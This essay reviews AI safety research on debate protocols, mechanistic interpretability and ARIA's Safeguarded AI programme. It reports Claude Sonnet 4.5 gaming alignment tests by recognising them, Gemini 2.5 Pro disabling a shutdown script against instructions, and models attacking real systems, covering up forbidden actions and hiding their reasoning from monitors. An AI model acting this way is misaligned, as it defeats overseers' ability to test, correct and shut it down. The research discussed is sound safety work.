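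This protocol works for each individual question and not just on average. Bob also has a good strategy that does not depend on Alice's, which should make training easier. But Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. A better protocol would have to exploit something else, such as the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, or some knowledge of how the judge reaches her answers. Li and colleagues find the second option implausible for human judges, since it would mean more or less reading the code that produces their judgements.

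Other theoretical work has not resolved the objection. In February 2026, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues showed in *Debate is efficient with your time* that a judge needs to read very little of a debate, only about 20 bits for an input of a million bits. One debater writes down every step of a computation, the other points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. But the proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the mistake, and the paper lists limited debaters as an open problem. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should pay more attention to what the debaters can learn.

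Experiments have mostly tested easier problems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training by debate made models less likely to exploit faults in an AI judge. It leaves to future work the tasks that no program can score, where methods like debate would be most valuable. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives some reason for caution about replacing human judges with models. Irving told Barnes that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation.

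Brown-Cohen and colleagues also discuss how debate might fit into a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to use. Marie Buhl, Pfau, Irving and another colleague sketched one in 2025, combining theorems about debate with experimental evidence. Irving and his co-authors now say the sketch "has a lot more holes to fill". It is a plan for research, and no company could responsibly release a powerful system based on it.

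### What a repair must do

Barnes and Christiano described the failure precisely enough to define what would fix it. The judge faces two long arguments, one true and one with a hidden flaw, and nearly every step she could check is correct in both. A repaired protocol must let the true argument win and the flawed one lose, without making the judge read everything or making the honest debater compute far more than the dishonest one.

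| Protocol | False argument with one hidden flaw | True argument that one error would ruin |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with the rules of 2020 | Can win | Can win |
| Complete written argument (2024) | Loses | Wins if it is short enough to write out |
| Prover and estimator (2025) | Loses on average | Usually loses |
| Li and colleagues (2026) | Almost always loses, after enough debates | Loses |

A protocol would meet the objection if it filled the last column with wins for arguments too long to write out. Barnes suggested starting from the fact that, in some true arguments, the debaters understand the subject well enough that they would have found any mistake quickly. Mathematicians can often see at once that a proposed lemma is false, but nobody can do the same for a claim about which range of numbers contains a factor of RSA-2048. A protocol could use this difference if the debaters could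 demonstrate it to the judge.

This objection is much more useful to a researcher than a general warning that clever systems will win debates by trickery. Brown-Cohen and Irving responded to it by defining stability, and Li and colleagues by proving how much stability can achieve. Barnes and Christiano could be so precise largely because they were insiders. They had already repaired the faults that better rules could fix, so they had good reason to say this one was different. They also published their examples, so people who disagreed with them could work on the same problem. MIRI's secrecy about its own failed programme had made that kind of work impossible.

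A precise objection can also draw attention away from others. One commenter asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what would happen if human judges had a consistent bias, such as rating cheerful claims as more probable. Irving called this a big issue and said it could undermine the method even before obfuscation became a problem. He also said that the guarantees fail if Alice is a much stronger model than Bob or can hide her thoughts from him. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debate can reach the correct verdict while a debater chooses true statements to influence the judge about something else.

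Researchers could run the next useful experiment without any new theory, by returning to the physics questions of 2020, preparing an honest and an obfuscated argument for each, and recording how often each kind wins. Barnes wants well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question and get the right answer very reliably, rather than merely beating a baseline. Irving agrees about the high standard. If a protocol accepted nearly all the honest arguments and almost none of the obfuscated ones, that result would answer the objection for questions of that sort. If it rejected both, Barnes's reply would remain unanswered.

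## Mechanistic interpretability: a team changes its goal

The critics of debate described one specific failure and said what would fix it. Critics of mechanistic interpretability have usually made a vaguer complaint, that they cannot see how explaining a network's computations would make AI safer. In December 2025, one of the field's leading teams, at Google DeepMind, announced that it had turned away from the field's most ambitious goal. Some of its reasons matched a 2023 critique that many people in the field had disputed.

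### Reading a network like a program

The ambitious goal is to reverse-engineer a whole network. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues compared this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes their hope that it would explain known safety problems, reveal new ones, and perhaps even anticipate the problems of models that nobody had built yet. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described the goal as a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

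Single neurons are the obvious place to start, but many of them seemed to have several unrelated functions. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept as an overlapping pattern of activity across many neurons. The overlap causes little confusion as long as only a few of the concepts are active at once.

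A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to recover the separate concepts. Researchers build and use one as follows:

1. They run the model on a large amount of text and record the activity of one layer at each word, as a list of numbers x.
2. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list of features, f₁, f₂ and so on. Each feature is a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus a constant, or 0 if that result is negative.
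3. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild x. Every feature has a fixed pattern, and the rebuilt activity x̂ is the sum of these patterns, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.
4. Training adjusts the weights and patterns to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …) as small as possible. The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second is a penalty that pushes most features to 0, and λ sets its strength.
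5. Researchers look at the passages on which a feature is strongest and give it a name.
6. They strengthen or remove that feature inside the original model and check whether the output changes as the name suggests.

A small example shows why the penalty matters. Suppose a layer has only two numbers and must represent three topics, with cooking as (1, 0), tax as (−0.5, 0.87) and football as (−0.5, −0.87). The first number is negative for both tax and football, so it has no clear meaning alone. An autoencoder that has learned these patterns can rebuild the activity for tax by using the tax feature alone, at strength 1. But the three patterns add up to zero, so cooking at 1, tax at 2 and football at 1 rebuild the same activity equally well. Only the penalty favours the readable answer, whose strengths add up to 1 instead of 4.

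The penalty also makes the copy less accurate. If λ is 0.2, the best strength for the tax feature is 0.9, because lowering it from 1 reduces the penalty by 0.02 and adds only 0.01 to the error. Researchers therefore have to trade accuracy against readability, and for some years they judged their autoencoders largely by how good that tradeoff was.

One common test is to put the rebuilt activity back into the model and record how much worse the model predicts the next word. Suppose the model's prediction loss is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 if researchers delete the layer's activity, and is 2.4 with the autoencoder's copy. The copy has then recovered 95 per cent of the difference. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, thought that people outside the field did not realise how bad such results were. By his estimate, inserting one of the best autoencoders usually reduced a language model's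 performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that this seemed true, but that nobody knew how to evaluate an autoencoder's quality. He guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

### Segerie's critique

Nanda had earlier published a list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce risk from AI. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher, rejected most of them in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He admitted that he had preferred overly strong claims, so that readers would have something definite to argue with. His broadest claim was that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, there is probably a better way to do it without it.

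Nanda's list included predicting future systems, with induction heads as the example. These are parts of a language model that help it continue a sequence it has already seen. They appear suddenly during training, which suggests that models can gain abilities abruptly. Segerie pointed out that researchers could detect the jump without looking inside the model, by testing at intervals during training whether it could copy random sequences. He thought interpretability nearly always explained things that someone had already found by other means.

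Another item was detecting deception, which for many people was the main reason for the research. Evan Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability. Only levels seven and eight offered some way to deal with a deceptive model, and Segerie thought the field had reached level two. Hubinger had also argued that there might be no deceptive plan to find. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, but it would still do something if it were put in one. Likewise, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have made no plans to do so but still take the chance when it comes.

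Segerie was most confident in his objection to enumerative safety, the idea of listing all of a model's features and checking whether any are dangerous. If a feature represents guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may just be able to recognise a gun. Dangerous abilities such as hacking are made up of parts that are harmless on their own. A model's awareness of its situation probably includes features for the date, its location and what its users need, and deleting those would make the model less useful.

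He also doubted that anyone could reverse-engineer a large network. After four revisions, one team's explanation of a network with just two layers restored 86 per cent of the network's performance on a simple task. Complete success worried him too, because anyone who could rewrite GPT-4 as readable code could also improve it, perhaps very quickly.

Segerie did offer alternatives. To study deception, he suggested trying to trick models into misbehaving, deliberately building small deceptive models, and watching for the abilities that deception requires. He also wanted more conceptual work and more work on getting people to coordinate. If DeepMind ever announced that it had caught a language model deceiving people, he expected the discovery to have come mostly from ordinary prompting.

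### "I don't see how"

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, replied that this was the wrong way to reason about novel science. He asked readers to imagine describing the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was, or Galileo having to justify astronomy by its practical value. Much of Segerie's post took the form "I don't see how X", and Ngo thought nobody would see how to do X until someone invented a technique for it. He considered interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought this was enough to recommend it.

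Segerie answered that the argument proved too much, and that people could judge a research direction only by examining its particular difficulties. Both had a point, because the critique mixes two kinds of objection. The problem with the two-layer network came from the limits of 2023 techniques, and a new technique might remove it. The objection about the gun feature is that even a complete and correct list of features would not show whether a model is safe. This would hold even if the technique worked perfectly, so it doesn't depend on anyone's lack of imagination. To answer it, a defender has to explain how to study the way features combine.

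Ngo also thought that so many people worked on interpretability mainly because no alternative seemed promising to them. He would have welcomed a solid case for other directions, which he thought was the best way to correct the balance. Segerie pointed to his list, and Ngo replied that he had listed the alternatives without really arguing that they were valuable. Segerie conceded this about governance and coordination, and said he hoped to write another post on them. By then they were arguing about how good a case a critic must make for his alternatives, which has no bearing on whether his criticism is right.

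Segerie and Ngo agreed more than their tone suggested. Based on Segerie's figures for junior researchers' projects, Ngo accepted that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight. Either of them could have given much the same advice to someone choosing a first project.

Hubinger also compared interpretability with the other methods, which he thought would struggle even more to detect deception. Segerie had quoted his reasons for expecting interpretability to struggle, but had left out this comparison. It is a reason to work on interpretability, but not to believe it will succeed. Another commenter suggested a different way to reach the principled understanding that Ngo wanted. Mathematicians already had several theories of how deep learning works, and the commenter thought that testing and extending these would produce it sooner than collecting observations from inside networks.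 Ngo doubted this, because such theories contained little about the real world that networks learn from.

Funders face a version of this dispute whenever they ask basic researchers for a theory of impact. They can't reasonably demand the eventual use of a discovery that nobody has made, but they can ask what the researchers expect to be able to do in a year that they can't do now, and whether a cheaper method already does it. Galileo could predict the positions of Jupiter's moons on a later night, and anyone with a telescope could check them, even though he could not have foreseen artificial satellites.

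Segerie later reviewed his own post. He was still glad to have written it, but said that some of its claims were now incorrect. Interpretability looked more feasible to him than it had before, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, although he still saw big problems with them. He stood by what he had said about the community's priorities.

### What DeepMind's team tested

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the field's unsolved problems in January 2025. Nanda and Anthropic's Jack Lindsey were among its many authors, and both of their teams changed their goals within two years.

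On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which means working directly on problems that matter for making AGI go well and measuring progress by experiment.

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping for a readable description of any activity in a network. They felt they had learned little about whether this was possible in the six months after the best-known early results. They had shown that nothing broke when they applied autoencoders to leading models, and they had found designs that copied the activity with less error. A perfect copy would have been wonderful, but nobody expected one, and nobody knew how a smaller error would affect what the tool could do.

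The team learned far more from predictions about particular tasks. One was about probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, like the lie detector that did badly in Finnish. The researchers expected a probe built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of text, because people can understand what it relies on. This was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing a piece of knowledge from a model.

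Autoencoders did better at finding things that nobody was looking for. Researchers used them to discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, to extract a goal that other researchers had secretly trained into a model, and to find planning that a model had not written down. The team concluded that autoencoders were useful, but not enough to justify how much the field was investing in them. It doubted that it could have reached this conclusion with any confidence from error scores.

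In Lakatos's terms, the better designs were revisions that led to no predictions beyond their own scores, while the claim about probes was a new prediction that failed. The failure is evidence against one hope for autoencoders, but weaker evidence against reverse engineering in general, since a description can be correct and readable without making a better classifier.

### An audit that had stopped working

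The team's leading example of the new approach came from Anthropic, and Nanda used it again in a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. This was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them, not because it had become perfectly aligned.

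Lindsey's team addressed this with a steering vector, a pattern of model activity associated with some property of a situation. Researchers can find one by taking the difference between a model's activity on prompts that have the property and on similar prompts that lack it. When the team subtracted the pattern for "this is a test" while the model ran, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8 per cent. Patterns from sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method, despite years of hope that they would be cleaner.

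Supporters of interpretability had long promised to expose models that behave well only in tests, and here they did so with a leading model before release. But the subtraction only partly removed the problem, so the true rate may have been higher. If a model had recognised tests in a way researchers couldn't isolate, it would have kept its perfect score.

In another case, the DeepMind team explained a model's behaviour without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that a shutdown would come before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and comply. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. Segerie had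 expected researchers to do most of this kind of work through prompting, and here the team did nearly all of it that way.

### A new goal

Nanda and colleagues said that the new work was not really mechanistic interpretability and that they did not much care what anyone called the team. Each project now needs a "North Star" (an aim that matters for safety) and a proxy task that researchers can carry out on today's models. Success at the proxy task should convince them that they have made progress towards the aim. They try the simplest methods first. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but only for a fixed period, often about two weeks. They then look for a task where their insights help.

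This is a full alternative to the old agenda for someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI over the next few years, but not for someone who wants to understand a network completely, and the team did not claim otherwise. The team could not rule out that the ambitious approach would work with more time and investment, and it did not want everyone to stop pursuing it. It thought the next researcher should probably do something more pragmatic.

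The team gave up the hope of a general assurance. If someone could explain everything a model does, they might be able to show that it has no hidden aims, but no number of completed proxy tasks would show this. The team itself warned against relying too much on proxy tasks. For example, a lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by catching models that think "I should lie now", but miss a model that deceives people strategically.

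Ngo saw the change as part of a wider retreat. He thought most of the alignment field was no longer trying to do anything that could solve the problem, and he asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. In his view, MIRI and Christiano had at least known what they were giving up, but younger researchers might abandon fundamental science before they understood it. He was mainly thinking of other work, and he considered pragmatic interpretability considerably more principled than most of it.

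One commenter replied that many researchers believe modest improvements can substantially reduce the risk, since most progress happens that way. Another asked whether the curiosity Ngo admired had also driven the dangerous progress in AI. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, but that with deep learning the field had paused this attempt in favour of measurable scores.

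Nanda and colleagues had already granted that the greatest insights may come from undirected work, and they disagreed among themselves about how much of it to do. But they expected researchers to do too much of it because it is enjoyable. They also wrote that persevering with a great idea is easier than knowing which ideas are great. The examples of Newton and Darwin are little help in judging new ideas, since everyone already knows theirs were great. A commenter who welcomed the change of goal cited Kuhn, who thought a paradigm gains its standing by solving a few problems that people in the field consider acute.

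Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for announcing the change when most people "pivot quietly", but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He was already sceptical of interpretability in 2021, when he left it out of a list of unsolved safety problems for that reason. He blamed the community for deferring too much to Chris Olah, one of the field's founders. Hendrycks deserves credit for his forecast, though predictions that an ambitious project will miss its goal are usually right. DeepMind's team also learned from its experiments that autoencoders are poor at building robust classifiers and good at finding surprises, which it could not have learned from his general scepticism.

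Christopher Potts of Stanford, whom Nanda and colleagues thank for making some of their points before them, has defended interpretability by pointing to fields that people once dismissed. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a few bad years settle the matter, but like the example of neural networks' revival, it leaves out the fields that never recovered.

A harsher objection is that the pragmatic approach produces no understanding. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 gives this some support, because researchers can subtract a pattern without knowing how the model recognises a test, and successful subtraction does not tell them which future tests the model will recognise. The shutdown study is better evidence against the objection. The researchers formed an explanation, changed the one thing it depended on, and saw the behaviour change as they expected, so they did understand something, though only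 about one behaviour in one setting.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year after DeepMind's announcement, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. Lindsey's team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into readable components. It now focuses more on research that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on basic research into how models think and generalise. Anthropic still describes the team's goal as explaining how models behave, including when a model's stated reasoning differs from what it is doing.

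One of Lindsey's reasons is that the rival methods are getting worse. People now catch many problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The other main reason is that models have misbehaved in the real world, for example by attacking computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model when it did so.

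This weakens Segerie's claim that there is usually a better way without interpretability. DeepMind's researchers could easily explain Gemini's behaviour because its confusion was evident in the text it wrote. If models stop writing such text, prompting them and reading their output will reveal less, and tools that examine their internals will be more useful even if those tools have not improved.

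### Back to single neurons

While both teams were moving away from the ambitious goal, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that it was closer than anyone had thought. Cammarata, who works there, now believes the field misread its early evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Olah found an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads it and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second example.

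He retrained that kind of image model with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. He could then easily interpret at least 99 per cent of the neurons in its last layer, where he had previously found almost none that made sense. He estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. Many neurons that seem to have unrelated functions turn out to have a single function that has expanded. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

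If Cammarata is right, the disappointing results with autoencoders are weak evidence about whether the ambitious goal can be reached, because researchers built autoencoders to untangle something that was mostly not tangled. DeepMind's team would still have been right to reduce its work on autoencoders.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on another Qwen model, which sends each word to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activity in these experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but this test was easy because the passages where it did not fire were random text. In a harder test, using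 the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activity word by word repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from deleting it.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest model and the largest, while the number of neurons needed for each word or part of a word rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A person who spent one second on each would need more than three days to read what the largest model did with a single word. AI agents can read much faster, but the goal was for people to understand the result, so somebody would still have to summarise it reliably.

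Other evidence supports Cammarata. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

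Their results depend partly on the Jacobian lens, the tool they used to read a neuron's contribution. A Jacobian records how small changes in a model's internal activity would change its later activity, and the lens averages many Jacobians from different places in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that some places contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average. Their improved version of the lens mostly discards these values.

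The neuron work has attracted commercial interest too. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. So the ambitious agenda may get funding even if the large companies' own teams focus on other work.

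Readable neurons alone would not answer Segerie's objection about guns, because a correct account of each neuron doesn't explain what thousands of them do together. There is now evidence both for and against his claim that other methods are usually better. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. These models scored lower on tests of that knowledge, but most of the forgetting methods appeared to have hidden it rather than removed it, and the neurons helped to show how. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.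 Explaining behaviour that nobody planted, such as the attacks on real systems that Lindsey's team has been investigating, would be harder and more useful.

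## Safeguarded AI: a public funder cancels part of its own programme

The interpretability teams at DeepMind and Anthropic could change their goals by working on something else, but a funder also has to deal with applicants, contracts and a published plan. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public agency modelled on America's ARPA, and it puts each programme under a director with a fixed term. Since 2024 it has run Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a central part of the programme but said its conviction in the vision was unchanged.

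### A model, a specification and a proof

The first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer usually known as davidad. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, complained that developers mostly rely on tests. A test can reveal a fault, but a model that passes may still misbehave on a prompt nobody tried. He proposed a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI act only after checking a proof that the action is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe the three components that such a system needs:

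- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

Powerful AI systems would help write the model and search for the proof. People would audit the model and the specification, and a simple program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it.

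Suppose an AI controls the pump of a water tank, and the level must stay between 100 and 300 centimetres. Each minute the pump can add up to 5 centimetres, and the world model assumes that customers draw between 1 and 4. If the level is h and the AI wants to add u, the level a minute later will be between h + u − 4 and h + u − 1. The verifier therefore allows the action only if

104 ≤ h + u ≤ 301.

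At least one pump setting always passes this check. At a level of 100 the AI can add 4 or 5, and at 300 it can add 0 or 1. Every allowed action keeps the level within bounds for the next minute, and there is always an allowed action after that, so the level stays within bounds forever. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI chooses u, so it holds even if the AI's goal is to empty the tank.

The guarantee does depend on the figure of 4. If the fire brigade draws 7 centimetres a minute, the level falls by 2 a minute even with the pump at full power, and a tank that starts at 150 is below its limit after 26 minutes. The proof is still valid, but one of its premises is false. The engineers could add fires to the model, but if a fire can last for any length of time, no controller will pass, because the pump is too weak. If they assume that fires last at most 30 minutes and that the tank can refill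 in between, the controller must normally keep at least 160 centimetres in the tank. The guarantee then holds only if both assumptions are true.

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each of n steps, a system with a valid proof will stay safe throughout with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one in 100,000 chance each minute, that minimum is 98.6 per cent for a day but only 0.5 per cent for a year. The tank may be much safer than that, since an error in the model need not cause harm, but the proof doesn't show that it is. A 99 per cent guarantee for a year would require an ε of about one in 52 million, and the engineers would have to justify that number with evidence about pipes and fires.

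### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Some early claims for this approach were very strong. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) wrote in *Provably safe systems* that such systems could counteract every risk in a long survey of AI catastrophes, including a terrorist using AI to design a virus.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to rule out bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by Dickson's figures software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. He thought predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even a correct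 proof about a DNA synthesiser would not show that the machine on the bench matched the one in the proof. Dickson concluded that researchers should look beyond formal verification for solutions to the worst threats, without saying where.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, made a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said the proponents had only moved the problem, because they would still have to convince him that the world model matched the world. He would rather they spent the time listing the threats and asking directly why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

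Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered that a model can include uncertainty, as the tank's does by allowing a range of draws. They also argued that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, in which case sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs to predict only that one plan will work, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. People might also be unable to audit the AI's own model of the world.

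Their last answer was that the objection applies to every safety method, because all of them rely on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes these assumptions explicit. If so, the objection, like the trilemma for RLHF, is no reason to switch methods. But the word "guaranteed" is still too strong, and it may lead people to stop checking the assumptions.

Omohundro, commenting on Dickson's essay, agreed with most of its specific points but drew different conclusions, partly because he expected people to face much more powerful adversaries within a decade. Such adversaries would make guarantees more valuable, but the need for guarantees isn't evidence that anyone can produce them.

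Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, replied to both critics in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argued that a model has to be accurate but not exact. For instance, people could make sure that a virus cannot infect humans without simulating a body, by checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell and refusing to make it if one could. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies. It would not cover every threat, since Dickson had noted that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence into a cell.

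Ammann also wanted a monitor that compares observations with the model and switches to a backup controller if they don't match. For the tank, the monitor would raise the alarm in the first minute of the fire. The backup could only run the pump at full power, which is not enough, but if the level started at 150, the operators would have more than twenty minutes to do something else.

She conceded that the approach does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommended it for electricity grids, supply chains and similar systems. This did not satisfy Hatfield-Dodds, who had attended the workshop where the proponents drafted their paper and liked the idea of adding formal tools to current practice. He complained in a comment that advocates discussed well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the method was feasible, but AI in general when arguing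 that it mattered. He admitted that these were often different advocates. He called the whole agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration.

### What ARIA cancelled

Dalrymple had designed the programme to produce demonstrations. Each of its three strands was supposed to refute a sceptical claim.

| Strand | Sceptical claim | Planned demonstration | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
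| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | A tool for experts to write models and specifications of their own systems | Continues with more money, under the name "Tooling" |
| Machine learning | An AI that provably meets a specification could not compete | A controller for a complex simulated system that beats controllers without proofs | Cancelled |
| Applications | Nobody would use such systems | An organisation that uses one in practice | Continues, but starts with cybersecurity |

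In June 2025 ARIA offered £18 million to a single nonprofit to carry out the whole machine learning strand (*Safeguarded AI* call for proposals, 2025). It had already paid a few teams to develop proposals. Applicants had until 1 October and needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders.

Dalrymple explained the cancellation in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary models would soon have many of the abilities the award was meant to develop, so a dedicated team would be worth much less. He told colleagues they would more likely than not select nobody. He had not considered abandoning the selection until ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed.

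ARIA then dropped a second planned funding call, on uses in physical systems such as energy networks, but let existing projects finish. On its current *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and says a separate team will attack that software.

In spring 2026 Ammann became director and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) attributes the change to the agency's fixed terms, which are typically three years. Dalrymple had served almost that long, so the change is poor evidence that anyone had lost confidence in the programme.

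### ARIA's reasons and the critics' reasons

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the changes. One is that AI progressed faster than expected, which led ARIA to move the £18 million to tools. The other is that a timely international agreement has become less likely. Dalrymple had hoped that rival powers would agree to use superhuman AI only inside gatekeepers. He thought they would have to believe that the path to safety would take less than fifteen years and give them more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI along the way. On its earlier *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA also says that events had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers no protection against people who run an AI without one, so the programme now aims to make society harder to attack.

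None of these is the critics' reason. ARIA would have had just as good a case for cancelling the award if Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds were completely wrong about modelling the world. Dickson had accepted that AI would get better at finding proofs, but doubted that it would soon be much help with modelling and measuring the world. ARIA therefore only seems to contradict him when he expected AI to help too late and Dalrymple cancelled the strand because it was helping so soon.

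ARIA was probably right to cancel the award. It was about 30 per cent of the programme's budget, and there is little point in spending public money for two years on a team to build what companies will release anyway. ARIA also kept the rest of the programme, unlike the British council that withdrew support from much of AI after the Lighthill report. The cancellation mainly hurt the applicants, who had been asked for proposals of 30 to 50 pages.

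The new plan relies more on AI that other people have trained. Dalrymple started the programme because he thought nobody could depend on current safety methods. Ammann now lists as an open question whether leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030, since this affects how much help they can give. Although the proof checker will catch a false proof from a badly aligned model, it will miss a subtle mistake in a world model that the AI helped to write, and the human auditors may miss it too.

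### Sound revision, or an objection left unanswered?

ARIA's plan for who would do the machine learning was always an auxiliary assumption, part of what Lakatos called the protective belt, so ARIA was entitled to revise it. The revision also implies that general-purpose models will soon do what the cancelled team would have done. ARIA has a good way to check this prediction, because it had asked applicants to propose measures of progress, score off-the-shelf tools on them, and forecast how much general improvements in AI would raise the scores. If ARIA published the best of these measures and tested new models on them every year, outsiders could see whether Dalrymple was right.

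The move to cybersecurity may be a good use of money, but even if ARIA's teams build a firewall that nobody can break, the critics will have no reason to change their minds. Software is the easiest case for a world model, because a program is already a system of symbols. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both approve of verifying software. HACMS, an American defence programme led by Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, had already shown that verified software could withstand expert attackers, even on a manned helicopter.

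However, Ammann had argued in her reply to the critics that securing critical software would be a big deal even if the method never extended to physical systems, so it would be unfair to call the move an excuse. Attacks on the new software could also provide some evidence about the objection. If attackers get in through hardware that the proof assumes is secure, they will have found a gap between the model and the world, and ARIA could publish how often this happens.

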